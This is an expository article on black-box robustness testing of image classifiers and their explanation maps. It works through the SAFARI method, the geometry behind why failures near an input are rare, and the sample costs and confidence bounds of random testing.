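# Finding rare failures in black-box robustness testing

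## What is being tested, and what counts as a failure?

A machine-learning model is robust if it gives the same answer when its input changes slightly. Image classifiers often are not robust. Changing each pixel by a few brightness levels, too little for a person to notice, can turn a correct label into a wrong one. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. Similarly, a tool that explains a prediction by highlighting the pixels behind it may highlight quite different pixels after an equally small change. A robustness test searches for such failures, which is hard when few of the possible changes cause one and the tester can only submit inputs and look at the outputs.

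### One image and its neighbours

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) used their method, *SAFARI*, to test classifiers and explanations together under these conditions. One of their datasets was CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1.

The neighbourhood, or norm ball $B(x,r)$, of one such photograph $x$ contains every image $x'$ within a distance $r$ of it. A common measure of distance is the largest change to any single number (the $L_\infty$ norm). On that measure, the radius $r = 0.03$ that Huang and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 lets each number move by up to 7 of its 255 brightness steps in either direction. Each number then has between 8 and 15 permitted settings, so the neighbourhood holds more than $10^{2700}$ distinct images. Huang and colleagues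 chose the radius with reference to the distance between images of different classes, so a neighbour of a cat photograph should still show a cat.

The classifier $f$ returns a score $f_i(x)$ for each class $i$ and predicts the class with the highest score. A separate explanation tool produces an attribution map $g(x)$, which scores how much each part of the image mattered to the prediction. One such tool, Gradient×Input, multiplies each pixel value by the rate at which the model's output changes with that pixel. *Evolutionary Approaches to Explainable Machine Learning* (Zhou and Hu, 2023) describes another, LIME, which samples inputs similar to the original, collects the model's predictions for them and fits a linear model to the results.

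A black-box tester sees only a system's inputs and outputs, while a white-box tester can also read its weights, activations or gradients. Each run of the system, called a query, takes time and compute. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) also applies the term "black box" to a system whose internals are known but too complex to reason about, so a very large network can be a black box even to people who have its weights. In SAFARI, the black box includes both the classifier and the explanation tool. Gradient×Input, one such tool, computes gradients, but the tester receives only the finished map, so the same test also works on LIME, which doesn't compute gradients.

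Some black-box interfaces return a score for every class, while others return only the winning label. A tester who can see the scores will notice if a photograph's score for "cat" drops from 90% to 55%, but a tester who sees only labels will miss the change because the label is still "cat".

### Two measurements and two misinterpretations

Huang and colleagues measure the state of the prediction with a classification loss:

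$$J = \max_{i \neq y}\,\bigl(f_i(x') - f_y(x')\bigr), \qquad y = \arg\max_i f_i(x).$$

Here $y$ is the class that the model assigns to the original image, and $J$ is the highest score among the other classes minus the score for $y$. Suppose the model classifies the original as a cat. If a neighbour scores 0.70 for cat and 0.25 for dog, then $J = -0.45$ and the prediction is unchanged. If another neighbour scores 0.40 for cat and 0.55 for dog, then $J = 0.15$. A neighbour counts as misclassified if $J$ is zero or above.

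*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) computes the same margin from logits, the raw scores that a network produces before converting them to probabilities. The conversion preserves the order of the classes, so it changes the size of $J$ but not its sign. Huang and colleagues define $J$ on probabilities, which would confine it to the range from −1 to 1, but they report a worst-case value of 22.43 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, so their experiments must have used raw scores. Because $y$ is the model's own answer for the original image, $J$ does not measure whether that answer was correct.

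For the explanation they use a discrepancy $\mathfrak{D}$, which in their main experiments is one over the Pearson correlation of the two maps. If $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the scores of pixel $k$ before and after the change, and $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the averages over each map, then

$$\mathrm{PCC} = \frac{\sum_k (a_k-\bar a)(b_k-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_k (a_k-\bar a)^2 \sum_k (b_k-\bar b)^2}}, \qquad \mathfrak{D} = \frac{1}{\mathrm{PCC}}.$$

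Two maps with the same pattern have a correlation of 1 and a discrepancy of 1, even if one is brighter overall. The discrepancy rises to 2.5 when the correlation is 0.4, and to 10 when it is 0.1. Huang and colleagues also tried mean squared error and an image-similarity index, and judged that correlation best matched the visible difference between maps. They treat correlation as running from 0 to 1, but it can also be negative. If one takes the absolute value, a map with every score reversed counts as identical to the original.

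A map can change a great deal even when the prediction barely moves. *Local Additive Feature Attribution (2026)* gives a geometric reason for this in networks built from ReLU units, the most common kind. The output of such a network is a surface made of flat facets. Crossing an edge between two facets hardly changes the surface's height, but it abruptly changes the slope, which is what gradient-based maps show.

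Combining the two measurements gives two misinterpretations:

$$\hat F = \{\mathfrak{D} > \beta \ \text{and}\ J < 0\}, \qquad \tilde F = \{\mathfrak{D} < \alpha \ \text{and}\ J \ge 0\}.$$

In $\hat F$ the class is the same but the explanation is different. In $\tilde F$ the class is wrong but the explanation is similar, so a user who checks the map sees no sign of the error. Huang and colleagues set $\beta = 1/0.4$ and $\alpha = 1/0.6$.

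| | Correlation above 0.6 | Between 0.4 and 0.6 | Below 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class unchanged | no failure | undecided | misinterpretation ($\hat F$) |
| Class changed | misinterpretation ($\tilde F$) | undecided | misclassification only |

The cut-offs are conventions. Huang and colleagues call them a rule of thumb, and in an appendix they use different bands, with 0 to 0.3 as weak and 0.5 to 1 as strong. Medicine and psychology tend to require at least 0.7 for a strong correlation, according to *Correlation Analysis and Verification of Railway Crossing Condition Monitoring*. For the same model, a neighbour with a correlation of 0.35 counts as a failure if the cut-off is 0.4 but not if it is 0.3.

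Which neighbours are counted also matters. *Rethinking Robustness (2025)* proposes judging an explanation method only on neighbours for which the model gives the predicted class nearly the same logit as before, on the view that a map should stay the same only where the model's output barely changes. Every definition of this type tests only whether a map is stable, so a map can pass while pointing to a misleading region. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models (2026)* points out this limitation in earlier work on robust explanations.

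LIME adds a further complication because it divides an image into patches before explaining it. On MNIST, Huang and colleagues estimated that about 69% of neighbours kept their class but received a different explanation. When they held the patches fixed, the estimate dropped to around $10^{-15}$. Most of those failures came from how LIME drew the patches, but a tester who saw only the finished explanation maps could easily have blamed the classifier.

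### Worst case and failure probability

After choosing a failure event $F$, the tester can ask different questions about it. A worst-case test checks whether the neighbourhood contains any failure, or measures how bad the most extreme one is. When testing explanations, Huang and colleagues look for the largest discrepancy among neighbours that keep their class and the smallest among neighbours that change it.

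A probabilistic test asks how often failures turn up. It needs a sampling distribution $q$, a rule for how likely each neighbour is, and computes the failure probability

$$P_F(x) = \int_{B(x,r)} \mathbb{1}[x' \in F]\; q(x')\, dx',$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}[x' \in F]$ equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If $q$ is uniform, as in SAFARI, this is simply the share of the neighbourhood that fails.

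The measure goes back to Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. They objected to relying on the worst case because the existence of a counterexample gives no information about how robust a network is. Their example is a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. Anyone is unlikely to train one that never errs, and proving it perfect would be intractable at that size, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether to deploy it. The manufacturer can at least compare a probability of failure with an acceptable level of risk. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, counted SAFARI as the only work until then to extend the idea from predictions to explanations.

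The two measures can differ widely for the same model. In *PRBench*, a benchmark of 229 trained models, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report both for ResNet-18, a widely used image network, on CIFAR-10. After ordinary training, the network stayed correct on 97.64% of uniformly random changes within a radius of 0.03, averaged over the images it had originally classified correctly. Its accuracy was 0.0% against AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks that searches for a failing neighbour. The worst-case measure counts an image as a failure if even one neighbour fails, so an image with one failing neighbour in a million is 99.9999% robust by the probabilistic measure but still fails the worst-case one.

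Adversarial training, in which the network learns from the worst neighbours an attack can find, raised the random-change figure by only two points, to 99.63%, but raised accuracy under AutoAttack from zero to 46.34%. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 94.85% to 83.83%.

The reverse pattern, in which a model passes in the worst case but often fails at random, cannot occur for a yes-or-no failure in the same neighbourhood. If no neighbour fails, random sampling cannot find a failure. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* that worst-case robustness never exceeds probabilistic robustness. With graded scores, the worst case can stay almost as bad while failures become much rarer. When Huang and colleagues penalised large gradients during training on CelebA, a set of face photographs, the lowest correlation among class-preserving neighbours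 only changed from 0.08 to 0.06, but the estimated probability of a changed explanation fell from roughly $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-30}$.

A drawback of the probabilistic measure is that it depends on $q$. Wang and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 16/255, about twice the radius above. It stayed correct on 97.21% of uniform perturbations and 95.28% of Gaussian ones. They then trained a generator to find, within a limited family of distributions, the one that caused the most errors. The network stayed correct on only 76.29% of perturbations from that generator. If the generator could put all its probability on one failing point, the result would equal the worst case. A failure probability therefore means little unless the tester states the distribution used, and Wang and colleagues concede that people rarely know the right one in practice.

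Zhao uses the worst case to assess security, where an opponent picks the input, and the probability of failure to assess reliability in benign conditions. That division seems sensible, though uniform noise in a norm ball doesn't accurately model any particular camera.

### Three testing tasks

Corso and colleagues wrote their survey for systems such as aircraft and self-driving cars, in which a failure unfolds over time. A test is a sequence of disturbances, such as the movements of other vehicles, and a failure is any outcome that breaks a stated safety property. In one of their examples, the property is that two aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. They distinguish three tasks, which also apply to images if "sequence of disturbances" is replaced with "neighbour".

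Falsification means finding at least one failure, even an improbable one. It suits a developer who wants to discover unknown ways the system can fail.

Most-likely failure analysis looks for the failure with the highest probability under the disturbance model, which is the $x'$ in $F$ that maximises $q(x')$. Under a uniform distribution, all neighbours are equally likely, so any failure is a most likely one and the task is the same as falsification. Under Gaussian noise centred on the image with the same variance in every direction, the most likely failure is the failing neighbour closest to the original in straight-line distance.

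Failure probability estimation, the most demanding task for the tester, computes $P_F$, the quantity that matters for acceptance and certification. A single counterexample is enough for falsification but leaves $P_F$ almost entirely unknown. Webb and colleagues' estimator, by contrast, also produces failing examples whenever it reaches the failure event.

SAFARI searches for the most extreme discrepancy, which does not quite match any of the three. In practice this serves falsification, because any discrepancy that crosses the threshold counts as a misinterpretation.

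All three tasks are difficult because, as Huang and colleagues argue, misinterpretations are normally rare events in a neighbourhood, so random search may use its whole test budget without finding one. A white-box tester could follow gradients towards a failure, but in their account a black-box tester has to use auxiliary information. This is some graded quantity that is available before any failure has appeared and suggests how near a sample is to failing.

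In SAFARI, $J$ and $\mathfrak{D}$ show how close a neighbour is to failing. Neighbours with $J = -0.45$ and $J = -0.02$ both keep their class, but the second is much closer to losing it, so a search can continue from there. To find a changed explanation under an unchanged class, the search can optimise $\mathfrak{D}$ from the start, because almost every neighbour keeps its class. To find a similar explanation under a wrong class, it must first raise $J$ to zero and then optimise $\mathfrak{D}$. Huang and colleagues use both quantities in a genetic algorithm, which searches for the worst case, and in subset simulation, which estimates the probability of failure. A tester who receives only labels learns the sign of $J$ but not its size, and so cannot distinguish the neighbour at $-0.45$ from the one at $-0.02$.

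## Why are failures so rare close to an input?

An image classifier can fail on some slightly changed version of almost every photograph and still classify nearly all random changes of similar size correctly, as the ordinarily trained ResNet-18 did on CIFAR-10. This is possible because an image has thousands of dimensions. The nearest failure lies in one particular direction, while random noise is spread over all the dimensions, so very little of it points toward the failure.

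### A flat boundary under Gaussian noise

The simplest model of a failure region is a half-space. Suppose the boundary between two classes is a flat surface at straight-line distance $\delta$ from the image, and every image beyond it fails. We add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each of the image's $d$ numbers.

Let the unit vector $w$ point from the image straight at the boundary. A noise vector $z$ crosses only if its component in that direction, $w \cdot z$, is larger than $\delta$. This component is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian numbers, and the squared weights add up to 1, so it is also Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, whatever the dimension. The failure probability is therefore

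$$P_F = P(w \cdot z > \delta) = \Phi(-\delta/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $t$.

The length of the whole noise vector does grow with the dimension $d$. Its squared length is a sum of $d$ terms that average $\sigma^2$ each, so a typical sample is about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ long. For a CIFAR-10 photograph this is about $55\sigma$, but only about $\sigma$ of that is towards or away from the boundary, and the rest is sideways.

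Suppose the distance to the boundary is a tenth of the typical noise length, so $\delta = 0.1\,\sigma\sqrt{d}$. A typical noise sample is then ten times as long as it would need to be to reach the boundary if it pointed straight at it.

| Dimensions | Example | Distance to boundary | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | one colour pixel | $0.17\sigma$ | 0.43 |
| 100 | 10 × 10 grey image | $1.0\sigma$ | 0.16 |
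| 784 | 28 × 28 MNIST digit | $2.8\sigma$ | 0.0026 |
| 3,072 | CIFAR-10 photograph | $5.5\sigma$ | $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| 150,528 | 224 × 224 colour photograph | $38.8\sigma$ | about $10^{-329}$ |

The boundary is equally close in every row, relative to the noise. Only the number of dimensions changes.

Probabilities this far into the tail are very sensitive to the distance to the boundary. Moving the CIFAR-10 boundary 10% further away, from $5.5\sigma$ to $6.1\sigma$, makes failures almost thirty times rarer. The half-space model therefore explains why failures are rare better than it predicts how rare they are for a given network.

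### Uniform noise in a cube

SAFARI samples uniformly from an $L_\infty$ neighbourhood, which is a cube. Each of the input's $d$ numbers moves by a random amount between $-r$ and $r$, with a standard deviation of $r/\sqrt{3}$. If every number has equal weight in the classifier's decision, the direction to the boundary is a diagonal of the cube, which reaches a corner $r\sqrt{d}$ from the centre. The noise along this diagonal combines many small independent amounts, so it is close to Gaussian, also with standard deviation $r/\sqrt{3}$. The corner is therefore $\sqrt{3d}$ standard deviations from the centre, or 96 for a CIFAR-10 photograph.

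A boundary at 10% of that reach is 9.6 standard deviations away, so a random neighbour crosses it with probability near $4 \times 10^{-22}$. Someone who knew the direction could cross it by moving each number by $0.1r$. At SAFARI's radius of 0.03, that change is 0.003, which is less than one of the 255 brightness steps.

Equal weights are an extreme case. If the classifier looks at only one number, a boundary at 10% of the permitted change catches 45% of neighbours, however many other numbers the image has. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, cover the cases in between. They compare the smallest change that crosses a flat boundary with the amount of random noise needed to cross it with some fixed small probability. For noise in a cube, the ratio of the two is, up to constants,

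$$\frac{\lVert w \rVert_1}{\lVert w \rVert_2} = \frac{\sum_k |w_k|}{\sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2}}.$$

This equals $\sqrt{d}$ for equal weights and 1 for a single weight. For a random direction it approaches $0.8\sqrt{d}$, which puts the 10% boundary of the CIFAR-10 example 7.7 standard deviations away and gives a failure probability of about $10^{-14}$. The protection therefore depends on how many inputs have a real influence on the decision, and a large image whose class depends on a few pixels gets little protection from its size.

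Franceschi and colleagues also analyse Gaussian noise whose components are correlated, and the protection disappears if that noise varies mainly along $w$. For example, if brightening all pixels together moves an image towards the boundary, a fault that does this could often cross it, even where independent pixel noise almost never would.

### When the boundary bends

Neural networks have curved decision boundaries. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out how curved a boundary can be before the argument for flat boundaries fails. They measure how far one must move in a random direction before the class changes. With a flat boundary, this distance is about $\sqrt{d}$ times the distance to the nearest failure, up to constant factors, because a random unit vector typically has a component of only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in the direction of the nearest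 failure.

They prove a similar result for curved boundaries that bend gently enough. To define the curvature $\kappa$, they fit the largest possible ball against the boundary from either side, at the point where the least room is available, and take one over its radius. For a single random direction the condition is

$$\kappa\,\delta \le \frac{0.2}{\zeta\, d},$$

where $\zeta$ depends on the confidence required. The condition is very strict. For two classes and 80% confidence, their formula gives a $\zeta$ of about 1,090, so with 3,072 dimensions the ball's radius would have to be more than 16 million times the distance to the boundary. Fawzi and colleagues did not check this directly, since $\kappa$ is hard to estimate in high dimensions. They plotted two-dimensional slices of real boundaries, which looked nearly flat except where two boundaries met, and tested the predicted distances.

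Those tests measured the distance to the nearest failure within a random subspace of $m$ dimensions, which the theory predicts is $\sqrt{d/m}$ times the overall minimum. They used four networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each. As $m$ fell from a quarter of the input's $d$ dimensions to a hundredth, the average distance stayed between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction. The agreement is close even though the networks may not meet the theorem's condition, but the smallest subspaces tested still had far more dimensions than a single random line.

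The same formula shows how much it helps to have even a limited choice of directions. A search confined to a random 1% of the dimensions can find a failure at ten times the minimum distance. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, a search along a single random direction has to go about 55 times the minimum distance.

Curvature can also make failures rarer than the half-space model predicts. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. It made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere, but a gradient-based search found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

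If the errors had filled a cap of the sphere, cut off by a plane at that average distance, they would have made up about 3 in every 100,000 points on it. The 10 million random points on the inner sphere would have included roughly 290 errors. There were none, so the real error regions must have been much smaller than such a cap.

### From errors in noise to errors nearby

The half-space formula also works in reverse. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from the share $\mu$ of noisy copies that a model gets wrong. If the boundary is flat, its distance must be

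$$\delta = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away from the input. In CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, the noise used to measure that error rate typically has a length of about 5.54, more than 20 times that distance. In three dimensions, the typical length would be only 0.17, so the nearest error would be further from the input than a typical noisy copy.

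Researchers tested the flat-boundary prediction on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate, then used a gradient attack to look for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to the error they found was close to the prediction. In one ImageNet example, 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda were classified as "miniature poodle". The noise had a length of about 31.4. The formula predicted a poodle error at a distance of 0.246 from the original image, and the attack found one at 0.189.

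A theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a version of this that needs no assumption about the boundary's shape. If any failure region has probability $\mu$ below one half under Gaussian noise, then

$$\text{median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest failure} \;\le\; -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

with equality for a half-space. For a given failure probability, a half-space therefore keeps failures as far as possible from the typical noisy copy. A region of any other shape brings them at least as close.

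The theorem is about distance from the noisy copies, but a tester usually cares about distance from the original image. Suppose that a model fails only outside a large sphere centred on the original and that 1% of noisy copies fall outside it. With 3,072 dimensions, the original would be about $57\sigma$ from the nearest failure, even though half of the noisy copies would be within $2\sigma$ of one. This is consistent with the theorem, so the evidence that real networks have errors near the original image comes from the attacks that Ford and colleagues ran.

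They also found an exception in an adversarially trained MNIST network that resisted small worst-case changes. Under Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.3$, its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. They attribute this to its boundary being far from flat, and earlier work had suggested that the network thresholds its pixel values. Gaussian noise has no maximum size, so it can move an input outside the small neighbourhood in which the network is robust, and robustness there does not guarantee robustness farther away.

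### How rare are misinterpretations?

Huang and colleagues used subset simulation to estimate failure probabilities for SAFARI's neighbourhoods and reported them as natural logarithms. The table gives the converted probabilities in brackets.

| Dataset | Images averaged | Same class, different explanation | Any wrong class | Wrong class, similar explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | −12.25 ($5\times10^{-6}$) | not given | −24.63 ($2\times10^{-11}$) |
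| MNIST | 100 | −3.87 (2%) | −24.28 ($3\times10^{-11}$) | −31.47 ($2\times10^{-14}$) |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | −0.79 (45%) | not given | −33.54 ($3\times10^{-15}$) |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | −18.63 ($8\times10^{-9}$) | −31.55 ($2\times10^{-14}$) | −71.46 ($9\times10^{-32}$) |
| CelebA | 10 | −31.43 ($2\times10^{-14}$) | not given | −70.71 ($2\times10^{-31}$) |
| CelebA | 100 | −21.58 ($4\times10^{-10}$) | −13.77 ($1\times10^{-6}$) | −70.82 ($2\times10^{-31}$) |

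If a misinterpretation makes up 45% of a neighbourhood, a tester would expect to find it within two or three random neighbours. If its share is $2\times10^{-31}$, no feasible number of random queries would be enough. But neighbourhoods contain so many images that, for a CIFAR-10 photograph, even a share of $3\times10^{-15}$ amounts to more than $10^{2685}$ failures.

The cube calculation makes the misclassification figures plausible. A probability of $2\times10^{-14}$ corresponds to a flat boundary about 7.6 standard deviations away. With equal weights, that boundary is 8% of the way to the corner of a CIFAR-10 neighbourhood.

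The failure in the last column is always the rarest because the neighbour must be misclassified, which is already rare, and its explanation must also stay similar. Its probability can therefore never exceed that of misclassification alone. On the 100-image averages for MNIST, only about one misclassified neighbour in 1,300 kept a similar explanation. A changed explanation under the same class also requires two things, but almost every neighbour keeps its class, so that condition excludes very few.

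A neighbour with a wrong class and a similar explanation is usually rarer than one with the same class and a different explanation, but not always. On 20 ImageNet photographs, the log probabilities of these two cases were −100 and −4.6 for Gradient×Input, but −77 and −99 for GradCAM, which produces coarse heat maps from a network's final convolutional layer. If the map hardly ever changes, neighbours with a different map are rare, and a misclassified neighbour is likely to keep the original map.

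The probability of failure also depends on the network. For Gradient×Input on CIFAR-10, the log probability of a changed explanation ranged from −20.3 to −8.5 across four architectures, so the probability itself varied by a factor of more than 100,000.

### Averages and radii

The two CIFAR-10 averages for the same type of failure, −0.79 and −18.63, correspond to probabilities that differ by a factor of more than 50 million. Ten images are a small sample, and converting an average log probability into a probability can badly understate how often failures occur across a dataset, because the result describes something like a typical image. Suppose one image has a log probability of −0.1 and another has −100. Their average is about −50, which converts to roughly $10^{-22}$, but if we pick one of the two images at random and then a random neighbour of it, that neighbour fails 45% of the time.

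PRBench, which averages the probabilities themselves, found that an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 failed on 2.36% of uniform changes at radius 0.03. SAFARI's table gives a failure probability of $2\times10^{-14}$ for the same dataset, radius and type of noise. SAFARI used a different network, but the difference in averaging probably accounts for much of the gap.

Zhang and colleagues also report that about 90% of correctly classified images failed on at most 1% of random changes, while 5% failed on more than 10%. The least robust tenth of the images therefore produced more than a third of all the failures. Random sampling may find failures quickly on a few images and be hopeless on most of the others.

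The radius needs the same care. Huang and colleagues give the MNIST radius as 0.3 in the main paper and 0.1 in the supplement. In the cube model, a boundary nine standard deviations away at radius 0.1 is three away at radius 0.3, so the failure probability rises from $10^{-19}$ to about 0.001. The MNIST estimates are therefore hard to compare with other estimates until it is clear which radius was used.

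### How training changes rarity

Training can make failures many orders of magnitude rarer. In SAFARI's MNIST experiments, adversarial training lowered the average log probability of misclassification from −24.28 to −84.15, or from $3\times10^{-11}$ to $3\times10^{-37}$. It also cut the probability of a changed explanation from 2% to about $4\times10^{-13}$, although it was meant to prevent misclassification.

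Huang and colleagues explain the link through the slope of the model's loss. If $K$ limits how fast the gradient of the loss $\ell$ can change, then

$$\lVert \nabla \ell(x') - \nabla \ell(x) \rVert \le K \lVert x' - x \rVert.$$

A small $K$ limits how far a gradient-based explanation can move and how fast the loss can grow, so it also helps keep the predicted class from changing. This was tested by penalising the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how quickly the gradient changes. On MNIST, the penalty reduced the rate of changed explanations to about $6\times10^{-10}$. Penalising only the size of the gradient reduced the rate to $2\times10^{-7}$, and on CIFAR-10 that penalty made misclassification about 70 times more likely.

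These gains can come with lower test accuracy, which on CIFAR-10 fell from 87.8% to 77.9% with the Hessian penalty and to 70.3% with adversarial training. The smallest probabilities are only upper limits, because the procedure stopped once an estimate fell below a log probability of −100. With adversarial training, the estimates for changed explanations reached that threshold on both CIFAR-10 and CelebA.

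PRBench compares more training methods, though only for classification, and the differences between them grow with the radius. At a radius of 0.12, four times the usual one, the ordinary ResNet-18 stayed correct on 47% of uniform changes. Training on uniform noise raised this to 70%, and adversarial training to 95%. Noise training kept almost all of the accuracy on unaltered images, at 94.2%, but AutoAttack still defeated the network every time. In terms of the half-space model, noise training makes the failure region smaller but leaves its edge close to the image.

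From results like these, Zhang and colleagues cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for training methods aimed specifically at random failures, since adversarial training already prevents most of them. Later results give some reason to doubt this. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang and colleagues give less weight during training to the most extreme adversarial examples. Compared with standard adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this raised robustness to random changes only slightly at a noise scale of 0.1, from 95.3% to 95.5%. At a scale of 0.2, it raised robustness from 77.0% to 80.6%, but accuracy under a gradient attack fell from 45.8% to 32.5%.

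## What does random testing cost, and what does finding nothing show?

The most direct way to measure a failure probability $p$ is to draw independent samples from the chosen distribution, run the system on each one and count the failures. If $k$ of $n$ samples fail, the estimate is $\hat p = k/n$. This method, called random sampling or simple Monte Carlo, works well when failures are common. But the number of samples it needs grows in proportion to $1/p$, and $p$ is often tiny in a high-dimensional neighbourhood.

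### The cost of an accurate estimate

Score each sample 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't. The score has variance $p(1-p)$, and averaging $n$ independent scores divides that variance by $n$. The relative error $\varepsilon$, the standard deviation of the estimate divided by the true value, is therefore

$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{p}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pn}}.$$

Solving for the number of samples gives

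$$N = \frac{1-p}{p\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

For a failure probability of $10^{-5}$ and a relative error of 10%, this is

$$N = \frac{1-10^{-5}}{10^{-5}\times 0.1^2} \approx 10^7.$$

On average $Np$ of those samples fail, which for small $p$ is close to $1/\varepsilon^2$. Estimating $p$ with a 10% error therefore takes about 100 failures, and a 1% error takes about 10,000, however rare the failure is. Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*, give the same rule for engineering simulations, where estimating a probability near $10^{-r}$ with a 10% error takes $10^{r+2}$ samples. One run of such a simulation can take days of computing time.

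The 10% is one standard deviation, so about a third of estimates differ from the true value by more than 10%. For 95% of estimates to fall within 10% of the true value, each test needs to find about 384 failures, almost four times as many.

The formula also reproduces a figure from SAFARI. For changed explanations on MNIST, Huang and colleagues report an average log probability of −12.25, or $4.8\times10^{-6}$, and a squared relative error of 0.0184, which is an error of about 14%. Random sampling would need

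$$N \approx \frac{1}{4.8\times10^{-6}\times 0.0184} \approx 1.1\times10^7$$

samples to do as well. Their table gives $1.13\times10^7$. They calculated this number and did not run the samples, as is clear from another entry in the same column, $4.68\times10^{31}$.

The time needed for $10^7$ queries depends on the system. On one Nvidia A100 processor, Huang and colleagues took 0.02 seconds to produce and compare 1,000 Gradient×Input maps for MNIST, so $10^7$ queries would take under four minutes. LIME took 99 seconds per thousand, so the same number would take more than 11 days. For CIFAR-10 neighbours with a wrong class and a similar explanation, the table lists $7.22\times10^{15}$ samples, which would take about 21,000 years even with Gradient×Input.

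Ordinary test sets are much smaller because they only have to keep the absolute error low. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, contrast the two cases using Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any failure probability. To be 95% confident that $p$ exceeds the observed rate by less than $t$, a tester needs at most

$$n = \frac{\ln 20}{2t^2}$$

samples, or about 15,000 for one percentage point. This is enough for a classifier that gets 12% of its test images wrong. It cannot separate a failure probability of $10^{-5}$ from one of $10^{-8}$, since both are far below one percentage point.

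### The cost of a first failure

Finding one failure takes far fewer samples than measuring how often failures occur. The first failure takes $1/p$ samples on average, or 100,000 when $p = 10^{-5}$, which is a hundredth of the number needed for a 10% estimate of the failure rate. At that rate, half of all tests reach a failure within about 69,000 samples, but one in twenty needs more than 300,000.

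Uesato and colleagues asked how many random episodes it takes to estimate the probability of failure to within a factor of three in 95% of tests. For a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing, it took 510,000. They ran 20 million to get a reference value whose two-standard-error margin was under 20% of the value.

| Goal | Expected failures | Samples if $p=10^{-5}$ | Samples if $p=10^{-8}$ |
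|---|---|---|---|
| First failure, on average | 1 | $10^5$ | $10^8$ |
| Within a factor of 3, 95% of the time | about 6 | $6\times10^5$ | $6\times10^8$ |
| 10% relative error | 100 | $10^7$ | $10^{10}$ |
| 1% relative error | 10,000 | $10^9$ | $10^{12}$ |

The first row gives the cost of falsification by random testing, and the last two are typical of failure probability estimation. A single failure leaves $p$ very uncertain. If one of 100,000 samples fails, the 95% confidence interval for $p$ runs from $2.5\times10^{-7}$ to $5.6\times10^{-5}$, a factor of more than 200.

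### When no sample fails

If no sample fails, the estimate is zero and the formula for relative error is of no use. The test still puts an upper limit on $p$. The chance that $n$ independent trials all pass is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

| Number of trials | Chance of seeing no failure |
|---|---|
| $0.1/p$ | 90% |
| $1/p$ | 37% |
| $2/p$ | 13.5% |
| $3/p$ | 5% |
| $4.6/p$ | 1% |

To get a 95% limit, find the value of $p$ at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

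$$e^{-pn} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, if $n$ independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability is about $3/n$. That is about 0.003 for a thousand trials and $3\times10^{-6}$ for a million.

Uesato and colleagues give an example in which the target is $10^{-8}$. A self-driving car company decides that one accident caused by its car outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles without one, so the car is worth deploying only if it causes an accident less than once in 100 million miles. They conclude that the company would have to drive at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that the car is below this limit. The rule of three requires 300 million miles, all without an accident. A car exactly at the limit would have a 37% chance of driving 100 million miles without an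 accident.

One accident during the test raises the required distance to about 474 million miles. If the company changes the software in response, the count arguably has to start again, because the earlier miles tested the old version.

The 95% describes the procedure, in that if the true failure probability $p$ were above $3/n$, fewer than one in twenty runs of $n$ tests would find no failures. A run with no failures is also compatible with $p = 0$, so it cannot show how far $p$ is below the limit or rank systems that all passed. Uesato and colleagues had this problem when they tried to pick the most reliable of 50 saved versions of the humanoid's controller. By the end of random testing, 36 of them had never failed.

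They later ran 160,000 episodes on each version to learn the true ranking, which took 231 processor-days in total. They assigned a failure probability of 1/160,000 to the two versions that still had no failures. This is more cautious than zero, but the 95% upper confidence limit is three times as high. A controller that fails once in 160,000 episodes on average would pass such a test 37% of the time.

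A clean run also says little about the worst case. Guided searches have found counterexamples that 10 billion random samples missed.

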